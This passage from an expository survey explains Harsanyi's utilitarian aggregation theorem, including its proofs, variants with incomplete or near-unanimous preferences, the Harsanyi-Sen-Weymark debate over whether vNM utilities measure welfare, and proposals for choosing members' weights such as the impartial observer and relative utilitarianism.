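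Now let w be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Ben a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 0.4 chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. If Ben gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent as well, so the group must value "apple, coconut" at 0.4w. If v is its utility for giving Ben a banana and Ann a coconut, the same reasoning values "coconut, strawberry" at 0.7v. Therefore

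x = 0.4w + 0.7v.

Other fruit would change only the 0.4 and the 0.7, so the group always multiplies Ann's utility by w and Ben's by v and adds the results. Two bananas have utility 1, so w and v add up to 1. If the group treats Ann and Ben alike, w and v are both 0.5 and x is 0.55. Strong Pareto makes w positive, because a banana for Ann and a coconut for Ben is better for her than two coconuts and no worse for him, and v is positive for the same reason with Ann and Ben swapped.

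The addition comes from comparing the two tosses. Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between them, so it can't matter to the group whether Ann and Ben are lucky together or separately. Anyone who thinks this should matter has to reject Pareto indifference for lotteries, even if they accept it for sure outcomes.

### A proof for any set of options

Fruit can go to one person without affecting the other, but each of the plans P, Q and R affects Ann, Ben and Cal at once. Coulhon and Mongin's proof covers such cases. It treats every lottery as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities, so that P is (100, 90, 5) and S is (0, 0, 0). As before, the attainable points form a convex set. The argument then has three steps:

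1. If two lotteries share a point, every member is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group gives them the same utility. The group's utility therefore depends only on the point.
2. An even mixture of two lotteries lies halfway between their points. The group maximises expected utility, so its utility for the mixture is also halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. Other proportions work the same way, so the group's utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the set.
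3. A function with this property on a convex set must have the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. For one member its graph is a straight line, and for two it is a flat, tilted surface.

Harsanyi's own proof went wrong in the third step. Coulhon and Mongin found his 1955 argument imprecise and his 1977 version faulty, in particular where he multiplied utilities by negative numbers. If we reverse the sign of every member's utility, the sign of the group's utility should reverse too, but there may be no lottery that gives the members those reversed utilities. For example, no lottery gives Ann, Ben and Cal (−100, −90, −5), because none of them can do worse than S.

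Coulhon and Mongin repaired the argument by measuring from a point inside the set, such as (53.75, 51.25, 27.5), the result of an equal chance of all four options. From there we can take at least a short step in any direction and an equal step in the opposite direction. The group's utility, measured from its value at that point, then scales correctly in both directions, and we can extend the formula to the whole set.

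The philosopher Michael Resnik noticed another oddity in 1983: Harsanyi seemed to assume that lotteries with special properties exist. In *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, Border (1985) pointed out that the theorem does not need Harsanyi's implicit assumptions. He proved it with a separating hyperplane, a flat boundary between two convex sets.

De Meyer and Mongin use the same device to find the signs of the weights. They look at changes in utility when the group switches from one lottery to another. If the group has a single member, we can plot the member's change on the horizontal axis and the group's on the vertical axis. The possible changes and all their multiples form a straight line through the origin. Pareto indifference and strong Pareto exclude the lower right quarter of the graph, where the member does not lose and the group does not gain. This includes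 the quarter's edges but not the origin. A line that avoids this quarter must slope upwards, and its slope is the member's weight.

With more members, the possible changes form a flat surface through the origin, and the Pareto conditions again exclude a convex region. A hyperplane separates the surface from this region. Because the surface extends equally far in opposite directions, it can stay on one side of the hyperplane only if it lies within the hyperplane. The hyperplane's equation then gives the weights, which are positive because the whole excluded region lies on one side.

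### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose Cal leaves the group, leaving Ann and Ben. The group adds their utilities but gives plan R a bonus of 12 because R is traditional, though neither of them cares about tradition. The group's utilities are then 190 for P, 120 for Q, 122 for R and 0 for S. No weights can produce these numbers, because R is worth 55 and Q is worth 60 to both Ann and Ben, so any weighted sum makes R worth eleven twelfths as much as Q. This group maximises expected utility but violates Pareto indifference.

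If the group need not maximise expected utility, it could rank lotteries by the product of its members' expected utilities. With Cal back in the group, this rule satisfies both Pareto conditions. P scores 45,000 and R scores 166,375. A coin toss between them gives the members expected utilities of 77.5, 72.5 and 30, whose product is 168,562.5, so the rule ranks the coin toss above both of its prizes. A weighted sum would put the coin toss's value halfway between theirs.

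The result also depends on the members' preferences. Suppose Ann is the only member and judges a lottery by its worst possible prize. She is indifferent between R and a coin toss between P and R, since R is the worst she can get either way. A group that maximises expected utility and respects her indifference must value P and R equally, although she prefers P. The same argument applies to every other pair of options, so the group is indifferent between all of them. If we also require strong Pareto, no group evaluation is possible.

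### Testing a proposed evaluation

The traditionalist group suggests a general test. A group utility fails to be a weighted sum exactly when there are two lotteries between which all members are indifferent and the group is not. With a finite list of options, we can search for such a pair as follows:

1. Write down every member's utility and the group's utility for each option.
2. Find the changes in the options' probabilities that add up to zero and leave every member's expected utility the same. This means solving one linear equation for each member and one for the total.
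3. Work out how each of these changes affects the group's expected utility. If any of them does, no weights exist.
4. If none does, solve for the weights and check their signs.

For Ann and Ben, the second step yields only one change, apart from its multiples. It raises the probability of R by 12 parts and lowers that of Q by 11 parts and that of S by 1. The options that become more likely form the first lottery, and those that become less likely form the second. The first therefore gives R for certain, while the second gives Q with probability 11/12 and S with probability 1/12. Ann and Ben each get an expected utility of 55 from either lottery, but the traditionalist group gets 122 from the first and 110 from the second.

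If we include Cal, no two different lotteries leave all three members indifferent, so the second step finds nothing. Any group utilities for the four options are then some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Peitler and Schlag point out more generally that, if the members' preferences are diverse enough, any vNM preference over the menu can be represented by some linear combination of their utilities. In such cases Pareto indifference excludes nothing, and we can detect a problem only from the signs of the weights.

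The next table shows a test of three groups. The first maximises the expected sum of its members' utilities, the second maximises the expected value of the smallest utility, and the third maximises the expected product.

| Group utility | P | Q | R | S | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Cal's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 195 | 170 | 165 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest | 5 | 50 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
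| Product | 45,000 | 180,000 | 166,375 | 0 | −21,450 | 24,325 | 150 |

The second group adopts Cal's utilities, because no one is worse off than Cal under any option. Cal is indifferent between Q and a lottery with a 10% chance of P and a 90% chance of R, so the group is too. This violates strong Pareto, because Ann and Ben both prefer Q.

The third group ranks lotteries by the expected product of its members' utilities, whereas the earlier group used the product of their expected utilities. The third group gives Ann a negative weight, even though its ranking of the four options looks reasonable. The effect shows in a choice between two lotteries. The first gives a 22 in 190 chance of P, and R otherwise. The second gives a 187 in 190 chance of Q, and S otherwise. Ben and Cal are indifferent between them, but Ann prefers the first, which gives her an expected utility of about 60.2 instead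 of 59.1. The group prefers the second, which has an expected product of about 177,000 instead of 152,000, and so overrules the only member who has a preference.

### When the weights are unique

If Ann prefers one of two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent between them, we can also work out her weight, since any difference in the group's utility must come from hers. Coulhon and Mongin proved that every member has such a pair of lotteries exactly when no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The weights are then unique once we fix the scale of each utility. If we multiply Cal's utilities by 1.8, we must divide Cal's weight by 1.8 to keep the same evaluation. The theorem therefore leaves the group to decide how large the weights should be.

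Four options have room for at most three independent utilities. Suppose a fourth member, Dee, joins, and her utilities are the averages of Ann's and Ben's, namely 95 for P, 60 for Q, 55 for R and 0 for S. If the group counts all four members equally, its utilities are 290, 230, 220 and 0. But it would get the same numbers with these weights:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
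| Dee ignored | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Nobody could tell from the group's preferences which description is correct. The same problem arises in any group with at least as many members as options. Coulhon and Mongin consider giving a weight of zero to everyone outside an independent subset of members, but concede that the choice of subset is arbitrary.

### Members who cannot decide

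The theorem assumes that every member can rank every pair of lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption for both the members and the group. They describe an undecided agent by a set of utility functions. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees, and leaves the pair unranked if the functions disagree about which is better.

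Suppose Cal does not know whether P is slightly better than the status quo or much worse. One of Cal's utility functions gives P 5 and another gives it −30, but both give the other options the same values. If the group adds utilities with equal weights, P gets 195 with the first function and 160 with the second, while Q gets 170 with both. A group that uses both functions cannot rank P against Q, even though Cal clearly prefers Q.

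Danan and colleagues proved that if the group accepts every unanimous judgement that one lottery is at least as good as another, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one utility function from each member, with no negative weights. The result needs a technical condition, which can always be met if, for instance, the members agree clearly enough about some pair of lotteries. The group may be more decisive than its members. For example, it could drop Cal's −30 and prefer P to Q.

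Pareto indifference alone gives a weaker result here than it does in Harsanyi's theorem. Each member can now enter the formula twice, with one utility function added and a different one subtracted. In an example with four outcomes, Danan and colleagues give the first member utilities of (1, 1, 0, 0). The second member has a set of utility functions, made up of (1, 0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) and all mixtures of the two. The group's utilities are (4, 1, 1, 0). No two different lotteries leave both members indifferent, so Pareto indifference holds automatically. One function per member cannot produce the group's utilities, because the second member would need a function that gives the first outcome 3, and none in the set gives it more than 1. The group's utilities do equal the first member's plus twice (1, 0, 1, 0) minus (−1, 0, 1, 0).

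Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that this approach allows the group to discard opinions its members hold. They add the principle that if some members prefer B to A and the rest cannot compare them, the group should not find A at least as good as B, since no member does. If there is a pair of outcomes that every function of every member ranks the same way, this principle requires the group to use every combination of its members' utility functions, each with some set of weights. The group could then no longer drop Cal's −30. If all members have the same set of functions, the two principles together require the group to adopt exactly that set, apart from changes of unit and zero.

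### Very large groups

Economists often model a population as a continuum, with one person for each number between 0 and 1. The sum of utilities then becomes an integral. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, present a version of the theorem that Lin Zhou proved in 1997. It assumes that people's utility functions vary continuously with this number and that there are two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way. If the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, its utility is a positive multiple of a weighted average of individual utilities.

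The theorem supports taking a weighted average but does not determine the weights, so they need not match the population. If 90% of people commute by bus and 10% by car, the theorem allows the group to give drivers 90% of the weight. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey stress this because applied economists usually average over the actual population and cite Harsanyi as their justification.

### When unanimity nearly holds

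Real groups may violate the Pareto conditions slightly, through error or because they attach a little value to something other than their members' utilities. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) asks how far the group's utility can then be from a weighted sum of its members' utilities. When every member finds x at least as good as y, he allows the group's utility for x to be lower than its utility for y by at most ε. He proves that a group meets this condition exactly when some weighted sum, with no negative weights and a suitable constant added, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery.

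The traditionalist group of Ann and Ben shows where the half comes from. Its worst violation is the one the test found, where both members are indifferent but the group's utilities are 122 and 110, so ε is 12. The group's utilities equal the sum of Ann's and Ben's except for the bonus of 12 on R. Adding 6 to the sum everywhere spreads the error evenly, so it is never more than 6, which is half of ε.

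| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's utility | 190 | 120 | 122 | 0 |
| Ann's plus Ben's plus 6 | 196 | 126 | 116 | 6 |
| Difference | −6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

No other choice of non-negative weights and constant does better. Nascimento shows that, for lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, the distance to the nearest such weighted sum is exactly half the worst violation. A group can therefore measure how far it is from adding utilities by finding the pair of lotteries on which it most overrules its members. The result also implies that if two lotteries' weighted sums are more than 12 apart, the traditionalist group ranks them in the same order as the sum does. Q and R have sums of 120 and 110, close enough for the bonus to reverse their order.

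The limit ε is in units of the group's own utility, so 12 is small only relative to the range from 0 to 190. If ε is as large as the whole range, any group passes. Nascimento gives an example, based on one of Weymark's, in which two members have opposed preferences over three outcomes. The first member assigns the outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the second assigns 0, 1 and 1. A group with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 is within 0.05 of a weighted sum. If the group instead assigns 0 to the second outcome, the worst violation is 1, which is the group's entire range, and no weighted sum fits the group's utilities better than a constant does.

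The weights can also be very unequal even when the fit is close. The group that adopts Cal's utilities ignores Ann and Ben, but giving each of them a weight of 0.01 would change its utility for any lottery by less than 2. Nascimento found that an approximate version of strong Pareto can hold for every positive ε even when the exact condition fails, because a tiny positive weight for the ignored member is enough. Members who want protection against being ignored need a minimum weight, which the Pareto conditions do not provide.

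## Whether the total measures welfare: Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi believed his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Sen objected that the theorem is about a sum of vNM utilities, and that nobody had shown that these measure welfare. The two argued about this in print during the 1970s, and neither persuaded the other. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, surveyed the exchange and restated Sen's objection more formally, in a form that many welfare economists accepted.

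### What choices between lotteries leave open

Other numbers besides an agent's vNM utilities also put lotteries in the order the agent prefers. Mongin and Pivato give the cubes and exponentials of those utilities as examples. Ann's expected utility is 60 for Q and 50 for an even chance of P or S. The cubes of these numbers, 216,000 and 125,000, are in the same order, as they are for any other pair of lotteries. We lose only the expected-utility formula, since 125,000 is not halfway between the cubes for P and S, which are 1,000,000 and 0.

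Weymark concluded that the group's formula is a sum only because we chose to write it in vNM utilities. If we represent Ann's preferences by the cube of her vNM utility instead, the formula must take the cube root of her number before adding it to the others. The group's ranking stays the same, so on this view the addition has no significance of its own. Sen objected that a utilitarian needs a measure of welfare that is independent of the theorem, and that Harsanyi had not supplied one. Without such a measure, we cannot ask whether the group maximises total welfare.

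Suppose somebody prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Every vNM utility function for this person has a larger gap between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. Mongin and Pivato point out that this inequality only restates the choice, and that the person may simply dislike risk. The inequality therefore doesn't show that the first $500 does the person more good than the second.

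Mongin and Pivato also separate a logical objection from a factual one. Sen was right, as a matter of logic, that the axioms do not make vNM utility a measure of welfare. The claim that vNM utility does not in fact measure welfare needs evidence of its own. In their view, the fiercest critics treat the first objection as if it established the second.

### Welfare as the square root of utility

In an essay in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), the economist John Roemer constructed a case in which the sum of vNM utilities does not measure total welfare. Alicia and Bogdan each care only about their own welfare, which is the square root of the cash they receive. They enjoy gambling enough to offset the aversion to risk we might otherwise expect. Their welfare when they face a lottery is the square root of its expected cash value, so they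 rank lotteries by expected cash, and cash is a vNM utility for both of them. If they divide $100, the sum of these utilities is 100 however they divide it. But total welfare is about 14.1 if they share the money equally and only 10 if one of them takes it all. Roemer was criticising another theorem of Harsanyi's, about an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, but his example applies to the aggregation theorem too.

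Now suppose Ann is like Alicia. Her welfare is 10 times the square root of her vNM utility, so it still runs from 0 to 100. Ben's and Cal's welfare equals their vNM utility, and we again multiply Cal's numbers by 1.8.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's vNM utility | 100 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Ann's welfare | 100 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 0 |
| Ben's utility and welfare | 90 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Cal's utility and welfare | 9 | 90 | 99 | 0 |
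| Sum of vNM utilities | 199 | 210 | 209 | 0 |
| Sum of welfare | 199 | 227.5 | 228.2 | 0 |

A group that adds vNM utilities chooses Q, although R gives its members slightly more welfare in total. In terms of welfare, the group is maximising

(Ann's welfare)²/100 + Ben's welfare + Cal's welfare.

The first term grows by 1 when Ann's welfare rises from 0 to 10, but by 19 when it rises from 90 to 100. So the group counts the same gain nineteen times as heavily when Ann is already well off, and no fixed weight on her welfare has this effect. A weight of 1.5 would reproduce the group's ranking of these plans. But Roemer objects to a similar repair of his own example, because if we may choose new weights for each set of options, the claim that the group maximises a weighted sum means nothing.

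He concludes that a group can keep Harsanyi's premises and maximise the sum of vNM utilities, as long as it doesn't call itself utilitarian. If it wants to maximise total welfare, it has to give up at least one of the premises.

### Whether welfare has a scale of its own

Harsanyi thought Sen's objection was only about words. He replied that if we evaluate policies by a weighted sum of vNM utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "camouflage operation". Sen was content to say that he knew his welfare numbers by introspection. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by asking what could make such numbers correct.

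Greaves grants that there are facts about which of two lives is better for a person. The dispute is about how much better, and she argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no settled meaning on that point. She compares this to asking whether a cubic box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "big" refers to the length of a side but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary usage does not decide between them. Physicists faced a similar choice when relativity theory replaced Newton's "mass" with two different quantities. On Greaves's account, Harsanyi gave "well-being" a precise meaning where it had lacked one, and given his premises, weighted utilitarianism is then true. Sen's question whether vNM utility is really welfare has no answer on this account, because there was no definite quantity to compare it with.

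Greaves relies on a common view in the philosophy of language, that a good interpretation of a word makes most of what people say with it true or reasonable, and picks out a fairly natural quantity. She does not claim that a word is meaningless unless we can measure what it refers to. The vNM scale does well by this standard of interpretation because it comes from judgements about what is better for a person. Other scales might not measure what matters. For instance, if we measured the difference between two levels of happiness by counting the distinct states between them, we might find many states between levels that everyone considers nearly equal. She presents this part of her case as tentative.

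Her argument is weakest where people can compare changes directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several ways to measure well-being without lotteries. The most general, which goes back to Alt (1936), uses rankings of changes. For example, we could ask Ann whether moving from a coconut to an apple is a bigger improvement than moving from an apple to a banana. If her answers are consistent enough, they define a scale, and Sen's question has content because we can check whether that scale matches her vNM utilities.

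Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, found conditions under which the two scales must match. The group satisfies Harsanyi's premises for lotteries and a parallel premise for changes, that it finds two changes equally large whenever every member does. Hosoya also assumes continuity, and that for any choice of one outcome per member, some single outcome is exactly as good for each member as the one chosen for them. He was suspicious of the result because none of these premises seems to connect attitudes to risk with the size of improvements, and he concluded that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it appears.

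In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark answered an earlier defence of Harsanyi by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that they had noticed a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denied that it gives a compelling moral reason to treat utility differences as meaningful. He also argued that another of Broome's proposals uses comparisons of strength of preference that the axioms do not contain.

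### Asking a utilitarian to rank lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from the independent measure of welfare that Sen asked for. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. Each member's welfare must order outcomes as the member's preferences do, but it may be any increasing function of the member's vNM utility, as Ann's is. They also require the utilitarian's ranking of lotteries to satisfy the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. They prove that, given continuity and enough variety among the outcomes, this is possible only if each member's welfare is itself a vNM utility.

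Suppose three outcomes give Ann and Ben welfare levels of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50). Each adds up to 100, so the utilitarian finds them equally good. By the vNM axioms, a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100) is then as good as (50, 50). But Ann prefers the toss, because it gives her an expected utility of 50, while her vNM utility is only 25 when her welfare is 50. Ben is indifferent between the toss and (50, 50), so Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer the toss, which conflicts with the utilitarian's indifference.

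For the general proof, consider the utilitarian's own vNM utility. On sure outcomes it must be an increasing function f of total welfare. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities, each of which is a function of that member's welfare. For two members, leaving out constants, this gives

f(w₁ + w₂) = g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂).

Moving one unit of welfare from Ann to Ben leaves the total unchanged, so g₂ must rise by as much as g₁ falls. The rise in g₂ depends only on Ben's starting point, so g₁ falls by the same amount wherever Ann starts. The graph of g₁ is therefore a straight line, and the same reasoning applies to g₂.

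This is a good answer to anyone who says the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it does not show that utilitarianism is true. If Ann's welfare is the square root of her utility, the same proof shows that utilitarianism is inconsistent with Harsanyi's premises. Greaves too accepts that if "well-being" had a definite meaning that differed from vNM utility, Harsanyi would have refuted weighted utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin also accept that critics may reject the premises themselves, for instance on egalitarian grounds.

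Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: if two members swap welfare levels, the outcome is neither better nor worse. The sum of vNM utilities violates this principle in our example. If Ann has welfare 50 and Ben has 0, the sum is 25, but if they swap levels, it is 50. The sum satisfies the principle only if every member's utility is the same function of welfare, so everyone must have the same attitude to risks to their welfare.

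The shape of that function determines how the group treats inequality. If it is a straight line, the group is utilitarian. If it flattens as welfare rises, everyone is risk-averse about their own welfare, and the group gives priority to gains for the worse off, which is called prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that everyone has the same attitude to risk, but suggest that if everyone must, risk neutrality is the natural choice.

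### The form that survives

Suppose we grant the whole objection. Mongin and Pivato point out that the theorem still restricts the group to an additively separable formula,

F(W) = f₁(w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ),

where W is any measure of the group's ranking, w₁, …, wₙ are the members' welfare levels, and F and the f's are increasing functions. The members' terms are still separate, so a trade-off between Ann and Ben cannot depend on how Cal is doing.

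The rule that maximises the smallest welfare level is not additively separable. Suppose the group can move Ann and Ben from (60, 50) to (70, 45). If Cal has 80, the move is worse under this rule, because the minimum falls from 50 to 45. If Cal has 10, the two outcomes are equally good, because the minimum is 10 either way. In an additively separable formula, Cal's term would be the same before and after the move, so it could not affect the comparison. A group that added utilities could, however, rank sure outcomes by the product of welfare levels. It would do so if every member's vNM utility were the logarithm of their welfare.

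*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010) derives a similar formula for an observer who distinguishes the chance of being a particular person from the risks that person faces. The f's in this formula apply to expected utilities and can change the group's ranking of lotteries, so the formula can accommodate concerns about fairness. In Harsanyi's theorem, the f's only convert one scale into another.

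### A theory of the good or a design for an agent

The debate so far has treated the theorem as part of a moral theory about which outcomes are better, but it can also serve as a design for an agent that acts on behalf of several parties, its principals. Critch's two nations, for example, need a machine that chooses consistently and never picks an option when another would be better for both. Neither nation has to believe that the machine's total measures anything good. We could also represent a principal's preferences by the cubes or exponentials of its utilities, but this doesn't matter here, because the machine would make the same choices once its formula was adjusted to match.

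Suppose an agent that acts only for Ann and Ben must choose between Q for certain and a gamble with a 67% chance of P and a 33% chance of S. The gamble gives Ann an expected utility of 67 instead of 60, and Ben 60.3 instead of 60, so both want the agent to gamble. An agent that maximises expected total welfare would choose Q, because Q's total is 137.5 and the gamble's expected total is 127.3. Ann and Ben would both have reason to replace it with an agent that adds their vNM utilities, even if they agreed that Ann's welfare is the square root of her vNM utility. Sen and Weymark's objection therefore does not count against this use of the theorem.

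The question of what the utilities measure returns if the agent acts for somebody who cannot state preferences between lotteries, such as a small child, because the designer then has to judge what is good for the child. It also returns if the principals want equal weights to express equal concern for their welfare. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales of the utilities already mean something. Ann and Ben could bargain over the weights without settling what their utilities measure, but to call the result fair they would need a way to compare what each of them stands to gain.

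## Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the members' weights, and in the example the winning plan depends on them. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Cal has a weight of c. The weighted sums are then 190 + 5c for P, 120 + 50c for Q and 110 + 55c for R. P wins when c is below 14/9 (about 1.56), Q wins when c is between 14/9 and 2, and R wins when c is above 2. Cal therefore needs at least 43.75% of the total weight to keep P from winning outright, and more than half for R to win.

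These thresholds come from comparing the gains and losses in each move between plans. Moving from Q to P gives Ann and Ben 70 more units between them and takes 45 from Cal, so it is worthwhile only if one of Cal's units counts for less than 70/45 of theirs. Moving from R to Q gives them 10 more and takes 5 from Cal, so the threshold is 2. A weight is therefore a rate of exchange between members. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes the same point geometrically, in that the slope of the Pareto frontier reflects the weights where the weighted sum is largest.

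Equal weights mean nothing until the group has fixed a unit for each member's utility, so the proposals below are all ways of choosing those units.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's own proposal, which he sketched in 1953, uses an impartial observer who must rank the plans without knowing which member they will turn out to be. For this observer, P is a lottery with equal chances of being Ann under P, Ben under P and Cal under P. Being Ann includes having her preferences as well as her place in the plan. Mongin and Pivato state the theorem with three assumptions:

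- The observer's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms for all lotteries over such positions.
- The group ranks any two lotteries over plans as the observer would, given an equal chance of being each member.
- Each member has vNM preferences, and an observer who was certain to be a particular member would rank lotteries as that member does.

It follows that the group's utility for any lottery p is

W(p) = (U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p))/n,

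where each Uᵢ is a vNM utility function for member i.

The weights are equal, but the observer's preferences set the units. Suppose the observer can choose between two coin tosses. In one, the observer becomes Cal under R or Ann under S, and in the other, Ann under R or Cal under S. Ann and Cal both have a utility of 55 under R and 0 under S, so an observer who prefers the first toss must count Cal's units for more than Ann's. If one of Cal's units counts 1.8 times as much as one of Ann's, and Ben's units count the same as Ann's, the observer chooses Q.

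In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) explained how an observer might make such judgements. He supposed that the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility from their circumstances and from personal traits, which depend on genes, education and experience. Anyone who knew these laws could work out how well off Ann or Cal would be. Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about these laws and must rely on rough estimates, which will often be wrong about people from very different backgrounds. But he thought a mistaken judgement could still be meaningful. He found some cases harder, such as judging whether admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

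John Rawls was probably the first to object that the observer gives up too much. We can reasonably ask people to ignore their own income or their taste for luxuries when they judge how to distribute money. But if the observer sets aside every preference, it is unclear who is making the judgement. The observer also cannot simply take on another person's preferences. In Mongin and Pivato's example, Alice can adopt some of the relevant traits of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them, and not the same ones for both.

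Rawls also rejected the equal chances. Harsanyi defended them with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no information about which is true. Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin each studied an observer who forms subjective probabilities instead, which generally makes the weights unequal. If the three members' units are comparable, an observer who assigns a one-third chance to being each member chooses P, while one who assigns a 45% chance to being Cal and splits the rest equally between Ann and Ben chooses Q. Mongin called this the difficulty of "many impartial observers". Prasanta Pattanaik had noticed in 1968 that the observer's attitude to risk is also personal, so even observers who agree on the probabilities may rank the plans differently.

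We could keep the equal chances because we value equality. Mongin and Pivato object that this defeats the purpose, since the observer's ignorance was meant to replace ethical assumptions. The thought experiment may still help members notice their own bias, but it doesn't determine Cal's weight unless they already agree on how being Cal compares with being Ann.

### Giving everyone the same range

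Relative utilitarianism needs no observer. It rescales each member's utility so that the member's worst option is 0 and the best is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. The next table shows the results multiplied by 100.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Ben | 100 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 0 |
| Cal | 9.1 | 90.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum | 209.1 | 217.6 | 216.1 | 0 |

Q wins narrowly. On the original scale, if Ann's weight is 1, the rule gives Ben 1.11 and Cal 1.82. Each rescaled utility is also a probability, so the rule gives equal importance to a one-percentage-point increase in any member's chance of getting their best option instead of their worst.

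In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They argued that independence of irrelevant alternatives must be dropped if comparisons between members must rest on the members' preferences alone. They mainly removed the part of the condition that makes the group ignore changes in the strength of preferences.

Peitler and Schlag have a simpler proof. They call an option comparable if each member finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options, where the lottery may differ from member to member. In one of their two theorems, they assume that adding or removing comparable options does not change how the group ranks the rest. The argument for Ann, Ben and Cal then runs as follows:

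1. Imagine three options, each of which is the best possible for one member and the worst possible for the other two. On the original scale they give the members (100, 0, 0), (0, 90, 0) and (0, 0, 55).
2. If Ann and Ben exchange preferences, the effect is the same as exchanging the labels of the first two options. A group that ignores names and labels must therefore be indifferent between those two, and likewise between all three.
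3. By Harsanyi's theorem the group adds weighted utilities, so 100 times Ann's weight, 90 times Ben's and 55 times Cal's must be equal. These are the weights of relative utilitarianism.
4. Now add P, Q, R and S. They are comparable, because each member finds each of them as good as some lottery between that member's best and worst options. The weights therefore stay the same, and they still do so when we remove the three imaginary options.

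The full proof derives the indifference in the second step from the other axioms. It also requires at least 2n + 4 conceivable options, or ten for a group of three, though not all of them have to be available to the group.

Other derivations start from different ideas of fairness. Mongin and Pivato note that Karni's version of the impartial observer ends with utilities that all run from 0 to 1. Uzi Segal used an assumption about dictators. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, adapted it to an arbitrator who compares whole rules for settling disputes. One rule always gives Ann everything she could gain over the status quo and leaves the others where they are, and similar rules favour Ben and Cal. Suppose the arbitrator is indifferent between these dictatorships, prefers any rule that is systematically better for the members, and obeys a strong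 form of the independence axiom when rules are mixed at random. Pivato proved that the arbitrator will then rank no rule above relative utilitarianism, with utilities measured from the status quo.

Pivato also considered someone who expects to face a long series of random disputes, with an equal chance of being in each position every time. For a certain class of distributions, this person expects to do better under relative utilitarianism than under any other rule that doesn't depend on the units in which members state their utilities. If the original units were comparable, the person would do better still under a rule that adds the utilities without rescaling them.

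Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo began instead with the rate at which a planner trades one member's rescaled utility for another's. We can observe this rate when the planner is indifferent between two lotteries and only two members care which is chosen. For example, suppose the first lottery gives P with a 12.44% chance and R otherwise, and the second gives Q with a 98.93% chance and S otherwise. Ben is indifferent between them, but Ann prefers the first by 1.24 points on the scale from 0 to 100, and Cal prefers the second by the same amount. A planner who is also indifferent must give Ann and Cal equal weight on that scale.

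None of these arguments shows that the members' ranges are equally important. If a decision determined whether Ann lived and which biscuit Ben ate, rescaling would still give both of them a range of 1. The rule suits a group that has no information beyond its members' preferences, or that has decided to ignore differences in how much each member has at stake.

### Equalising the spread instead of the range

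Even a group that wants to give its members equal influence need not equalise their ranges. Sen pointed out in 1970 that setting each member's worst option to 0 and making that member's utilities sum to 1 would be just as symmetric. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reports that computer scientists who study voting and allocation usually assume that utilities sum to 1, often only because earlier papers did. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one should not equalise the gap between the best option and the average.

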